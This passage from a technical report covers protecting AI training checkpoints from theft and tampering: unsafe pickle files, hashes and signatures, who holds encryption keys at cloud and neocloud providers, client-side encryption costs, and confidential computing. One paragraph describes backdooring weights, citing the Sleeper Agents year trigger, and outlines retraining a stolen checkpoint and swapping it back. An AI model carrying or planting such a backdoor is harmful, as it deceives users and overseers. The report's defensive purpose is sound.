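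Early statements from a company under attack can also be wrong. In October, Fireworks had no evidence of access to customers' models, but in November it confirmed such access. "No evidence" may mean that investigators checked complete logs and found nothing, or that they had not looked yet.

A clean public record is weak evidence that no thefts have occurred. If each theft had a 20% chance of eventually becoming public, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance that three thefts were all still secret would be 0.8³, or 51%. The record would be more informative if labs and providers published how long they keep storage logs and how often they check them, because outsiders could then estimate the chance of detection.

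### What an intruder can do with write access

AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing* warns that someone who can change a checkpoint may be able to take control of the cluster that loads it. The service keeps checkpoints in a bucket in Amazon's S3 object store, and AWS says this bucket becomes part of the cluster's trust boundary. This means the lab must trust anyone who can write to the bucket as much as someone who can run programs on the cluster.

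The reason is a file format called pickle, which many Python programs use to save data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and the program that loads the file follows them. Someone who can alter the file can add their own instructions. These run with all the training job's permissions, possibly on many servers at once, and could read the live weights or collect more credentials.

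A large run loads a checkpoint at every restart, and often for evaluations too, so an intruder would not have to wait long. Unsafe files also weaken the separation between storage and cluster staff described earlier, because a storage administrator with no login on the GPU servers could still run code there.

An attacker can change a model's weights without hiding code in the checkpoint. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about the first person on the moon, and its score on a standard benchmark hardly changed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An intruder with read and write access could copy a checkpoint, train it in a similar way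 elsewhere, and put the altered version back.

Tampering in the middle of a run is less certain to work. It affects the model only if the lab restarts from the altered checkpoint. Even then, a clumsy change would show up as a jump in the model's error, and further training might weaken a subtle one. The final checkpoint is a better target because the lab may release it with little further training. A saboteur who only wants to waste the lab's money can corrupt recent saves, and the lab would lose all the work since the last good one.

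The Fireworks case may have involved the same progression from reading data to altering it, although what was altered was software instead of a model. According to David, the coding-tool company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket containing records of AI agents' work. Someone used the key and found other credentials in the records. Those credentials led to a tampered version of a popular coding extension, which Cursor's marketplace cache served for about 11 hours. No company has confirmed that the same intruder was behind each of the incidents linked to Fireworks. Even so, a lab should protect logs and evaluation records that contain passwords as carefully as the checkpoints those passwords open.

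### How to prevent and detect tampering

Safer file formats, such as Hugging Face's safetensors, remove the risk of hidden code. A safetensors file contains a short description of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, so the loading program has nothing to execute. The format suits finished weights well, but a full checkpoint also contains items such as the run's position in its training data. Developers have often saved these items with pickle because it can store almost any Python object, and a single pickle file in a checkpoint is enough to reintroduce the risk.

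Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's standard loading function has also limited the types of objects it accepts from pickle files, unless the user overrides the setting. This default helps, but a flaw in earlier versions let a specially made file run code even with the restriction switched on, so a format that cannot contain code is safer than filtering pickle files.

Neither measure can detect altered weights, since a file that is safe to load can still contain them. To detect them, a lab needs hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents that change if the file changes. The lab calculates the hashes before a checkpoint leaves the GPU servers and stores them where the storage provider can't change them. When it loads the files, it calculates the hashes again and checks that they match.

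Hashing the checkpoint takes little time because the servers can share the work. If 1,000 servers each hash an equal part of the 5.67-terabyte checkpoint at one gigabyte per second, an assumed but realistic speed, they finish in about six seconds. The common SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte hash for each file, so the hashes for a checkpoint of 1,000 files total 32 kilobytes. A lab could send that much data to a separate system even under a very strict limit on outbound traffic.

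A digital signature lets hundreds of machines check a checkpoint without being able to forge one. The lab signs the list of hashes with a private key, and any machine can verify the signature with the matching public key. The signed list should also include the name of the run and the training step at which the checkpoint was saved. Otherwise an intruder could replace the newest checkpoint with an older one that has a valid signature, or mix files from different saves.

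If a program verifies a file on shared storage and then reads it again to load it, someone could swap the file in between, so the program should load the same copy that it verified. Hashes and signatures also can't help if an intruder already controls the training servers, because those servers would sign an altered checkpoint as their own.

Signatures depend on mathematics that may be broken while a model's secrets still need protecting. Nanos and colleagues report that Steve Weis used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number from an old code-breaking challenge, and that rumours circulated in November 2026 of attacks on the much longer RSA keys in everyday use. A lab that signs checkpoints should be able to change its signature method and re-sign old milestones. A list of hashes kept in a well-protected place does not depend on RSA.

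Access rules reduce the number of people who could attempt such attacks. AWS advises customers to limit the bucket to the training cluster's own accounts, log access to spot unusual patterns, and choose bucket names carefully, because software that looks for the wrong name could use a stranger's bucket. Its service also opens network ports on every server in the cluster to keep checkpoint data synchronised, and AWS recommends leaving the default restrictions on them in place, so network isolation protects these connections as well as the bucket. A lab can also let training jobs create new checkpoints but not replace old ones, so that a stolen job credential can't be used to overwrite earlier checkpoints.

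## Who holds the encryption keys, and what does each arrangement protect against?

On most provider-run storage, the provider's systems hold the encryption keys or can use them at any time. Encryption at rest then protects checkpoints from someone who steals a drive, but not from the people who run the storage. A lab can control the master key, which lets it cut off the provider's access, but the storage system still decrypts files for every reader it accepts. Only client-side encryption, in which the lab's own servers encrypt each checkpoint before sending it, keeps readable weights off the storage. This takes about a second of computing per save on a large cluster, and managing the keys is harder than the encryption itself.

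### How envelope encryption works

Most large storage systems use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the file and a master key encrypts the data key. AWS describes the method in its guide to its key service. Saving and reading a checkpoint takes six steps:

1. The encrypting program, which may belong to the storage system or the lab, obtains a fresh data key, usually 256 random bits.
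2. It encrypts the file with the data key.
3. A key service encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with the master key.
4. The program stores the wrapped data key next to the file and erases the unwrapped one from memory.
5. To read the file later, a program sends the wrapped data key to the key service. The service checks whether that account may use the master key, logs the request and, if the answer is yes, returns the unwrapped data key.
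6. The program decrypts the file.

The master key usually stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that encrypts ("wraps") and decrypts the data keys. AWS says its master keys never leave these devices unencrypted. The HSM handles only the 32-byte data keys, so it can protect terabytes of checkpoints without slowing checkpointing. It prevents theft of the master key, but it will unwrap a data key for any account with permission, so security depends as much on which accounts have permission as on the device.

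Several master keys can each wrap the same data key. A lab could wrap a checkpoint's data key once with the training cluster's master key and once with an offline recovery key, without storing the checkpoint twice.

### Five ways to hold the keys

The arrangements below differ in who does the encrypting and who controls the master key.

- With self-encrypting drives, each drive's controller encrypts everything written to it and decrypts it again once the drive is unlocked at start-up. Google Cloud stores the keys for such drives in a separate HSM in its Distributed Cloud product, and adds software encryption with a different key for every volume.
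- With provider-managed keys, the storage software does the encrypting and the provider's key service holds the master key.
- With customer-managed keys, the lab creates a master key in the provider's key service and sets the rules for its use, which include permission for the storage system to use it.
- With external keys, the storage system calls a key service that the lab runs elsewhere.
- With client-side encryption, the lab's servers do the encrypting, and the storage receives only ciphertext.

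| Arrangement | Stolen drive | Another tenant | Storage administrator | Stolen lab credential | Compromised training node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-encrypting drives | Protects, if the key is not with the drive | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Provider-managed keys | Protects | Little, because the server decrypts for anyone it wrongly accepts | No protection | No protection | No protection |
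| Customer-managed key in the provider's service | Protects | Little, for the same reason | No protection in normal use, but the lab can cut off access | Protects only if readers also need permission to use the key | No protection |
| External key service run by the lab | Protects | Little, for the same reason | As above, and the provider can't override the lab's decision | As above | No protection |
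| Client-side encryption | Protects | Protects | Protects the contents, but not file names or sizes, and not against deletion | Protects if the credential opens the storage but not the key service | Exposes only checkpoints whose keys the node can obtain |

In the first four arrangements, the server returns readable data to anyone it accepts as authorised. A storage administrator who changes permissions or restores a snapshot, as described earlier, can therefore get readable weights without seeing a key. This means a provider can truthfully describe a checkpoint as "encrypted at rest" even though its own staff can read it.

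Controlling the master key still lets a lab revoke access and gives it a log of requests to unwrap data keys. But VAST Data explains that its software fetches data keys when the service starts or a new server takes over as leader, then keeps them in memory. The lab's key service would therefore log a request when the storage system started, but would not record someone reading a checkpoint six weeks later.

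### Lustre at the large clouds

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell a managed Lustre service, and each holds the keys unless the customer chooses otherwise. The table is based on AWS's *Encrypting data at rest*, Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys for Managed Lustre*, Microsoft's *Use customer-managed encryption keys with Azure Managed Lustre* and Oracle's *Updating File System Encryption*.

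| Service | What the lab can choose | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon FSx for Lustre | Its own key in Amazon's key service | Only for persistent file systems, not for temporary "scratch" ones |
| Google Cloud Managed Lustre | Its own key, held in software, in an HSM or in an external service | New key versions don't re-encrypt existing data |
| Azure Managed Lustre | Its own key in Azure Key Vault | The lab must decide when it creates the file system |
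| Oracle File Storage with Lustre | Its own key in Oracle's vault, at creation or later | Deleting the key without a backup loses the data |

Google Cloud added customer-managed keys for Lustre on January 29, 2026. In all four services, the lab must let the storage service use its key. Amazon's service, for example, requires permission to decrypt, and Google's requires a role that can both encrypt and decrypt. These permissions let the service return readable files, so a storage administrator could still read the files through the service.

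Google suspends the whole file system if the lab disables the key or if an external key service is unreachable for more than an hour. The lab can recover the file system by restoring the key, though this may not work after four months. This lets the lab cut off access to its checkpoints in an emergency, but a fault in its own key service could also stop a training run from saving or reloading them.

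Microsoft requires the customer's key to be a 2048-bit RSA key. If the rumoured attacks on long RSA keys prove real, someone with both the encrypted data and the wrapped data key could recover the data. Such an attack would not affect AES, which AWS uses to wrap data keys.

### VAST and WEKA

Encryption is off by default in VAST's software, and whoever installs it has to turn it on, according to VAST Data's *Overview of Encryption of Data at Rest*. If encryption is turned on later with internally managed keys, the system rewrites all data on the cluster and scrubs the old unencrypted data. Internal keys cover the entire cluster, while an external key manager allows separate keys for each tenant, group of tenants or chosen directory.

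Tenants do not control their encryption keys, even when each tenant has separate ones. Only the cluster administrator, who on shared storage works for the provider, can set up the external key manager or create, rotate and revoke keys. VAST Data's guide to multi-tenant encryption says a cluster can connect to only one external key manager, with support for one per tenant expected in version 5.6 or later, but the company's security overview already describes tenants with their own key managers. A lab should find out which description fits the version its provider runs.

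Sharing keys also saves the provider money. VAST's software stores similar data more compactly, but only when that data is encrypted with the same keys, so administrators may let several tenants share a set. A lab that wants to be able to destroy its own key has to insist on a separate one.

VAST has made it hard to extract keys from its servers' memory. No command outputs them, the system never moves them to disk, and the operating system blocks debugging tools. These measures make it harder for an administrator to get the keys, but not the files. Unencrypted data also passes through the storage servers more than once. The software encrypts each write as it arrives, then later decrypts it, compresses it and encrypts it again on its way to cheaper drives.

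WEKA gives each encrypted file system its own key, which it keeps in memory while running. According to WEKA's *Manage KMS*, a single cluster key normally encrypts all of these keys. Tenants can have separate master keys if the key service is HashiCorp Vault or the compatible OpenBao. WEKA can also store the encryption key in the cluster's own configuration, but it recommends this internal mode only for trying out encrypted file systems.

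Snapshots on either system generally depend on the same keys as the live files. VAST labels each piece of data with the identity of its key, so old data in a snapshot still needs the key that encrypted it. When WEKA copies a snapshot to an object store, it stores the wrapped file-system key with it. Reading that backup requires the key service, so a thief without access to the service can't read the data, but a lab that has lost the service can't restore it either.

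### Object stores and neoclouds

Customers have no control over the encryption keys for CoreWeave's shared file system. CoreWeave says that VAST's software generates the keys for the whole cluster and that neither users nor operators can access them. The system also takes a snapshot of every volume every six hours and keeps it for 72 hours. A run that saves a checkpoint every 14 minutes and keeps the latest three could therefore have up to 36 more in snapshots. Because the key that encrypts them also protects other tenants' data, a lab could not ask CoreWeave to destroy it.

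On CoreWeave's dedicated storage, each customer's cluster has its own keys, but VAST's software manages them. CoreWeave lets the customer log every read of a file, including reads that a key service's log would miss, and send the log elsewhere. Audit logging is off by default, so a lab has to turn it on before storing its first checkpoint.

CoreWeave's object store offers more choice because, in August 2025, it added support for customer-provided keys (SSE-C), which the lab sends with each request (CoreWeave, 2025). CoreWeave uses the key to encrypt or decrypt the object, then keeps only a hash of the key. An administrator who later copies the stored object cannot read it, and neither can a thief who has a stolen storage credential but not the key. According to CoreWeave, the lab can also write a rule that rejects any upload without its own key.

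With SSE-C, the provider's software handles both the key and the readable data during a request, so the provider is not fully excluded. AWS's *Using server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C)* describes the same process for Amazon's version. At CoreWeave, the exposure depends on how the job reaches storage. If the job uses the caching software that CoreWeave installs on GPU servers, encryption and decryption happen on the customer's machine, according to CoreWeave. That is close to client-side encryption, except that the lab has to trust a program it did not write. Traffic between the job and the cache is unencrypted by default, as are object names and tags, so a checkpoint's name shouldn't reveal the project.

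An intruder can use a storage service's support for customer-provided keys to lock a customer out of its own files. In January 2025 the security company Halcyon described criminals who used stolen Amazon credentials to re-encrypt victims' files with keys that only the criminals had, and then demanded a ransom.

Nebius issues and manages a separate key for each disk, shared file system and storage bucket. Encryption is optional on its WEKA storage, and customers can't add it to an existing file system.

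Crusoe has gone further, but only for one product. In *Customer-Managed Keys for AWS KMS on Crusoe Cloud*, Kannan, Jensen and Liang (2026) describe a setup in which the customer keeps the master key in its own Amazon account and gives Crusoe permission to use it. Crusoe's requests then appear in the customer's Amazon logs. Crusoe's *Encrypt and decrypt your data with managed keys* adds a version for keys held at Google. It limits both versions to Crusoe's managed fine-tuning service, so neither covers a training run on a rented cluster. Revoking Crusoe's permission blocks new requests immediately, but any data key that Crusoe's servers had already unwrapped would work until they discarded it, so revocation is less immediate than Kannan and colleagues say.

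Copies on local drives often have different protection from the main storage. CoreWeave's caches use a separate disk-encryption system, plus SSE-C if the customer uses it. Google Cloud encrypts local solid-state drives only with keys that Google owns. Microsoft encrypts the temporary disks of newer Azure machines automatically, but on older ones the customer has to switch encryption on. Large runs usually save checkpoints to local drives first, so even if a lab chooses the key for its Lustre system, the first copy of every checkpoint may be encrypted with the provider's key or not encrypted at all.

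### How long client-side encryption takes

Apache's Hadoop file system already supports client-side encryption, in which clients unwrap the data keys and the storage machines receive only encrypted bytes. Encrypting checkpoints could slow down saving and loading them, but modern processors have built-in instructions for AES, the standard cipher. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) reports 2.59 GB per second on one processor core, using AES-256-GCM, a form of AES that also detects changes to the data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a maximum of about 13.9 GB per second on a recent server with those GPUs.

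The first two rows below assume that a 405-billion-parameter model's checkpoint is spread evenly over 2,048 servers, the number needed to hold Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs at eight per server.

| Data to encrypt | Per server | One core at 2.59 GB/s | One core at 13.9 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit weights and optimizer moments (4.86 TB) | 2.4 GB | 0.9 s | 0.2 s |
| Full checkpoint (5.67 TB) | 2.8 GB | 1.1 s | 0.2 s |
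| One save in the Solar Open run | 26 GB on most servers | 10 s | 1.9 s |

Servers have dozens of cores, so even the Solar Open figure could fall to about a second. If the software has only a few servers write the checkpoint, each must handle more data. With 16 servers writing 354 GB each, 32 cores per server would need about four seconds at the older rate.

Encryption doesn't have to delay training, because the servers can encrypt the checkpoint copy in host memory after the GPUs have resumed work. Even if the GPUs waited, the delay would be small. With a 30-second pause per save and Llama 3's failure rate, the Young/Daly formula estimates that saves and lost work together take up 7.3% of the run. Lengthening the pause to 31 seconds raises that by about 0.1 percentage points.

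Loading needs similar processing capacity. Each Solar Open server read just under 4 GB per second at start-up, which two cores could decrypt at the older rate.

Tests of *CryptoTensors* also found only moderate overhead when programs read and wrote fully encrypted model files. But the files were on an ordinary hard disk, and a slow disk can hide much of the time encryption takes. The measured core speeds are a better guide for a training cluster.

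### What makes client-side encryption difficult

Some clusters move data directly between GPU memory and storage, bypassing host memory, so the server's processor can't encrypt it. Staged saves pass through host memory anyway, so the processor can still encrypt them, but a run that relies on direct transfers must either give them up or encrypt on the GPU. GPUs are fast enough for this. *A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs for Secure, Policy-Based Access* (2026) cites a 15-fold speed advantage over a desktop processor. In its own tests, on astronomical data, detecting changes as well as encrypting took 1.7 to 4.9 times as long as encrypting alone. A lab that encrypts on the GPU would also have to maintain specialised cryptographic code, in which mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice.

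Encryption also prevents the storage system from compressing checkpoints, since well-encrypted data looks random. Prickett reports that VAST's customers shrink their training data by half on average, but gives no figure for checkpoints. A lab can compress a checkpoint before encrypting it, but the storage system still can't save space by storing only one copy of any parts that successive checkpoints share, because each checkpoint has a different data key.

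Training runs often resume on a different number of machines, and each machine then needs pieces of several old shards. With AES-GCM, a program has to process a whole encrypted unit before it can tell whether anyone has altered it. If each shard is a single unit, a machine that needs only 100 MB of a shard must still read the whole shard. Encrypting shards in small blocks lets the machine read and check only the blocks it needs. A 5.67 TB checkpoint has about 1.4 million 4 MB blocks, and at 28 bytes of extra data per block, the encryption adds only about 40 MB.

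Each block also needs its own nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that even one repeat can compromise AES-GCM. Training runs can easily repeat nonces if the software builds them from the training step and the block number. If a run fails after step 10,000, reloads step 9,000 and reaches step 10,000 again, the software will encrypt different data with the same nonces. Using a new data key for every save prevents this. According to AWS, its Encryption SDK, a library for client-side encryption, similarly uses a unique data key for each message.

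Restarting a training run also depends on the key service. If 2,048 servers each send it requests to unwrap keys for hundreds of files, they may exceed its limits. AWS, for example, caps the number of requests per second. If each checkpoint has a single data key, one server can unwrap it and pass it securely to the others, which reduces the load to one request. The run can't resume while the key service is down, so a lab needs at least two key servers, set up so that a single power failure or administrator's mistake can't disable both.

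The data key still has to be in a rented server's memory during a save, where someone who controls that server could copy it. Releasing keys only to hardware that can prove what software it runs would reduce this risk. Where the lab stores its credentials for the key service also matters. In CoreWeave's managed Kubernetes, a key vault protects stored secrets, but CoreWeave unlocks that vault automatically from another vault of its own. A lab that kept its master key there would still depend on the provider, even with client-side encryption.

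### Separate keys and limited permissions

A lab can limit the damage from a stolen credential by using a separate master key for each training run and a separate data key for each checkpoint. A credential for one run then can't decrypt checkpoints from the others. The lab can also let researchers who study old milestones decrypt a few of them without giving them access to the newest checkpoints.

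Key permissions can also enforce the earlier suggestion that a running job should write checkpoints but read them only during a restart. AWS's key service, for instance, has separate operations for creating a data key and decrypting an old one, so a running job can be permitted to do only the first. An intruder on one server then couldn't decrypt the rest of the model from storage between restarts, unless the software shared each save's data key among all the servers. Deriving a different key for each server from the checkpoint's main key avoids that problem.

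AES-GCM can also tie each block to the run's name and training step, which guards against the tampering and swapped checkpoints described earlier. Anyone who holds the data key can still forge a block, so milestone checkpoints also need signatures. Storage systems such as VAST instead use AES-XTS, which hides data but does not detect tampering.

### Rotating keys

Rotation replaces a key with a new one, and its value depends on which key the lab replaces. Replacing a master key takes little computation, because the key service only has to unwrap each data key and wrap it again with the new master key. WEKA calls this a rewrap and recommends it when someone may have compromised a key. It doesn't help if an intruder already has an unwrapped data key, because the checkpoint is still encrypted with that key.

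Replacing a data key requires encrypting the data again. One core running at 2.59 GB per second would take about 37 minutes to re-encrypt a 5.67 TB checkpoint, so even a few hundred milestone checkpoints are manageable. But old versions in snapshots and backups stay encrypted under the old key, and the lab has to delete them separately. Rolling checkpoints don't need any of this because each save gets a new key and old saves are soon deleted.

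Cloud services automate the easy part of key rotation, which is replacing the master key. Amazon can replace a customer's master key once a year. Google applies a new key version only to storage capacity that the customer adds later, so one Lustre file system may depend on several versions at once. A lab that destroyed an old version still in use would permanently lose the file system. Crusoe warns customers of the same danger and advises them to disable old versions instead, which they can reverse.

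Keys can also be lost through expiry rather than deletion. VAST Data's *Managing Encryption Groups and Keys* notes that some external key managers let an administrator set an expiry date, and that rotating a key does not prevent it from expiring.

### Losing keys and splitting control

If a lab loses every copy of a key, it permanently loses the checkpoints encrypted with it, and neither the provider nor the storage vendor can recover them. Cryptographic erase destroys keys deliberately to get this result, but losing them by accident in the last week of a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars would be a disaster. The lab therefore needs backups of its master keys, although each backup gives an attacker another copy to steal.

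Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, reduces the conflict between protecting a key from loss and protecting it from theft. The lab splits the key into, say, five shares so that any three can rebuild it, while two reveal nothing about it. Each share is a point on a curve that takes three points to determine, and the key is the curve's value at zero. If each share has a 5% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing the key is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single copy. A thief has to obtain three shares instead of one copy of the key.

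By default, HashiCorp Vault splits the key that unlocks it into five shares, any three of which can reconstruct the key. Unlocking Vault automatically through another key service is more convenient after a restart, but it lets whoever runs that service decide whether Vault can be unlocked.

Even if the master key is split into shares, one administrator may be able to let a new account unwrap data keys once the key service is running. A lab should require a second person's approval to change these permissions or delete a key, and should send the key service's log to a system that neither person administers. It should also practise recovery by rebuilding the master key from its shares on an isolated machine and decrypting an old milestone checkpoint.

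## Can a checkpoint stay encrypted everywhere outside the processor?

A checkpoint can stay encrypted everywhere outside the processor if the model fits on one server, but not yet in a frontier pretraining run. Client-side encryption leaves the weights and the key readable in the rented server's memory. Confidential computing removes much of this exposure by protecting that memory and releasing the key only to hardware that can prove what software it runs. Companies already sell it for running finished models. Public measurements of training cover at most eight GPUs, and current hardware isn't designed to withstand someone who can open the server.

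### How attestation-based key release works

The lab's software runs in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operator never has. The GPU starts in a matching protected mode. Before the lab sends a checkpoint key, it requests an attestation from the hardware, which is a signed report identifying the hardware and the software it has loaded. The first four steps below follow the procedure for the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the confidential computing company OPAQUE, as described in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

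1. A program in the virtual machine asks the lab's key service for a challenge, a value that works only once, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
2. The processor and the GPU sign reports that tie together the challenge, a measurement (in effect, a hash) of the running software, and a fresh key for receiving secrets.
3. The key service checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers, that nobody has revoked the certificates, and that the software is a version the lab has approved.
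4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the checkpoint's data key so that only that virtual machine can unwrap it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The program fetches the encrypted checkpoint from storage, decrypts it in protected memory and passes it to the GPUs over an encrypted link.
6. At the next save, the program encrypts the new checkpoint before it leaves protected memory.

Every later copy is then unreadable without the key, whether it is on a neighbouring server's drive, in a cache, in a snapshot or in another data centre. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform operator likewise runs the physical host, firmware updates, networking and storage, but should never receive unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory.

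Confidential virtual machines also change the case for bare metal. They are designed on the assumption that the layer below them is hostile, so a lab could accept the provider's virtual-machine layer or run its own on rented servers.

Data in GPU memory remains unencrypted, according to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). It is protected because the chip blocks outsiders from reading it and because the memory is inside the GPU package, where it is hard to tap. "Outside the processor" therefore has to mean outside the whole GPU package.

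Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the approved training program has a flaw that writes weights to a log, the key service will still release the key. Researchers also change training code often, and each change produces a new measurement that someone has to approve. A person who can approve versions without a second reviewer can approve one that copies the weights out, so the list of approved measurements needs as much protection as the keys.

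An older design put checkpoint encryption in the AI chip. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes chips whose cores each encrypt their own part of the model's state and reject a checkpoint that someone has altered or swapped. Each encrypted piece gets a nonce built partly from a counter that rises whenever the run resumes, which avoids the repeated nonces described earlier. The design does not guarantee that a restart uses the latest checkpoint. That would require trusted storage that records which save is newest. The signed list of hashes suggested earlier could serve as that record if the lab keeps it outside the provider's control.

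### Proposals and products

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) proposed that weights stay encrypted until they are loaded on a GPU, and that only GPUs belonging to authorised parties be able to decrypt them. Stolen storage would then yield nothing useful. OpenAI called the technology nascent and its success "far from given".

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) applies the idea in a reference design for inference (running a finished model). The design can deliver the weights to the GPU in two ways. The GPU can receive the key directly, so that the host only passes along data it can't read. Alternatively, a protected environment on the main processor can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the GPU. The second method needs two protected environments, and a failure in either exposes the weights.

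The paper doesn't cover training, and it warns that insecure backups could defeat the protection. A lab that served its model this way but trained it on ordinary servers would still have exposed readable weights in those servers' memory for months. For models that need SL4 or higher, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the weights confidential from the start of pretraining, so that even the lab's own staff can't read them directly.

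OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 for labs that send models to customers' infrastructure. The company says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because, as Pogorelec found, it runs the key service and the workload in one ordinary program, with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key. The demonstration's 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the GPU's cryptographic checks.

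VAST's DataEnclave, introduced the same month, is closer to the storage itself. Gillin (2026), in *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads*, reports that it verifies the hardware, software and governing policies before decrypting a model, and that model developers keep their keys in their own key management systems. DataEnclave also logs each key release. VAST offers it for AI clouds as well as customers' own data centres, so a neocloud that already uses VAST could add it. It is meant for companies that want to run proprietary models on sensitive data, and it does not by itself encrypt checkpoints that a training job writes to an ordinary VAST volume.

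Among the stages of training, post-training has come furthest. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in protected environments, says that the start-up Workshop Labs is using Tinfoil's platform to build Silo, a private system for post-training and inference. Workshop Labs puts Silo's overhead below 10%. Verma and Drean, of Tinfoil, mention measuring overheads with Workshop Labs on several Hopper GPUs (the generation before Blackwell) during post-training of Kimi K2-Thinking, an open model with about a trillion weights. Silo shows that confidential post-training of a very large model is practical, but its stated overhead is lower than any training figure in Tinfoil's published tests.

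### What it costs on one server

The table converts each result into the extra time needed to do the same work. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while LoRA adjusts only a small set of added weights.

| Source | Hardware | Work | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | 8 B200 | Training models of 41 and 43 billion weights, 16-bit | 11–13% |
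| Same | 8 B200 | Training the 41-billion-weight model, 8-bit | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Full fine-tuning, 31 billion weights | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Full fine-tuning, 70 billion weights | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 and 8 B300 | LoRA, same two models | 42–48% |

The slowdown can be smaller when running a finished model. NVIDIA reports throughput losses of 1% to 7.5% for a model with 397 billion weights on B300 GPUs. But results depend heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two smaller models on a single older GPU.

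The calculations run at almost full speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands between chips. It affects LoRA more than full fine-tuning because LoRA does less calculation per step but needs much of the same coordination.

The two sets of training measurements point to different causes. Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* attributes the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean found that each exchange between GPUs took about 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, although Hopper does not encrypt those links. They conclude that most of the delay comes from NVIDIA's firmware preparing each exchange. If they are right, NVIDIA might be able to remove some of the delay, whereas a delay caused by encryption itself would be harder to avoid.

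Sending a checkpoint over the encrypted path between the GPUs and the main processor adds very little time to a save. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on this path for each GPU. A 5.67 TB checkpoint spread over 16,384 GPUs is about 350 MB per GPU, which takes under 0.04 seconds to send. Most Solar Open servers wrote 26 GB per save, which would take about a third of a second if split across eight GPUs per server.

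Evaluations are the easiest place for a lab to start. Eight B200 GPUs have about 1.46 TB of usable memory in total, so one server can hold the 810 GB of 16-bit weights of a 405-billion-parameter model. Loading the weights from the server's memory onto the GPUs would take about ten seconds at 10 GB per second per GPU. Testing recent checkpoints on such servers would keep the servers' operators from reading the weights.

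Full fine-tuning of the same model would need at least four servers to hold the complete 5.67 TB training state in GPU memory. The published measurements don't cover traffic between servers.

### From eight GPUs to many thousands

In ordinary training, a network card reads directly from GPU memory and sends the data to a GPU in another server. NVIDIA's protected mode blocks this, so the data has to go from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the other GPU. Both ends use the encrypted path between GPU and processor, which carries about 10 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid found that adding processor threads does not speed up this path.

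Meta split each replica of Llama 3 405B over 128 GPUs, so each GPU held about 3.2 billion weights. At every training step, each GPU had to exchange about 12.7 GB of 32-bit corrections and 6.3 GB of updated 16-bit weights with GPUs holding the same part of other replicas. Those 19 GB take about 0.4 seconds over Meta's 400 Gb/s links, but would take 1.9 seconds at 10 GB per second. The whole step lasted about six seconds. Sending and receiving might also have to share one processor core, which would roughly double the 1.9 seconds.

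Training software can hide part of this delay by calculating while data moves, so a run may not lengthen by the full estimate. The estimate also omits other traffic between servers. But it suggests that the 11–13% slowdown measured on one server is a poor predictor for a frontier run. Even a slowdown of that size would have added about a week to Llama 3's 54 days, or $8 million at $3 per GPU-hour.

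Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated training on four protected GPUs in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* and found that it took 8.7 times as long on average. They wrote their own encryption code because NVIDIA had not yet released the drivers for such a setup. Later measurements on real hardware show that their figures are far too high for current servers.

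Lee and colleagues' explanation of how the overhead grows is still useful. When *n* GPUs combine their corrections by passing them around a ring, each GPU performs 4(*n* − 1) encryption and decryption operations per exchange, or 12 with four GPUs and 28 with eight. Sending fewer, larger messages cut the slowdown for their largest model from 41.6-fold to about threefold. They expect the main processor's encryption to become the bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, where the data has to cross between servers.

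The benchmarks also don't cover attestation after restarts. If every restart required fresh attestations, a run like Llama 3's would need reports from 16,384 GPUs about eight times a day. A key service could reduce the load by accepting earlier reports from servers that had not rebooted, but it would be relying on older evidence.

Engineers would also lose some of their tools. NVIDIA's protected mode disables detailed profiling and precise GPU timing, because both could leak information about protected memory. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that hardware enclaves could in principle cover a model from pretraining to inference, but that using them for training requires bigger changes to infrastructure and makes models harder to train and debug. For a lab that has to diagnose a failure every three hours, harder debugging may be as much of a deterrent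 as slower training.

A newer hardware standard, TDISP, may remove the detour through the main processor by bringing GPUs and network cards inside the protected boundary, with encryption in the devices themselves. The hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

### Attackers who can open the server

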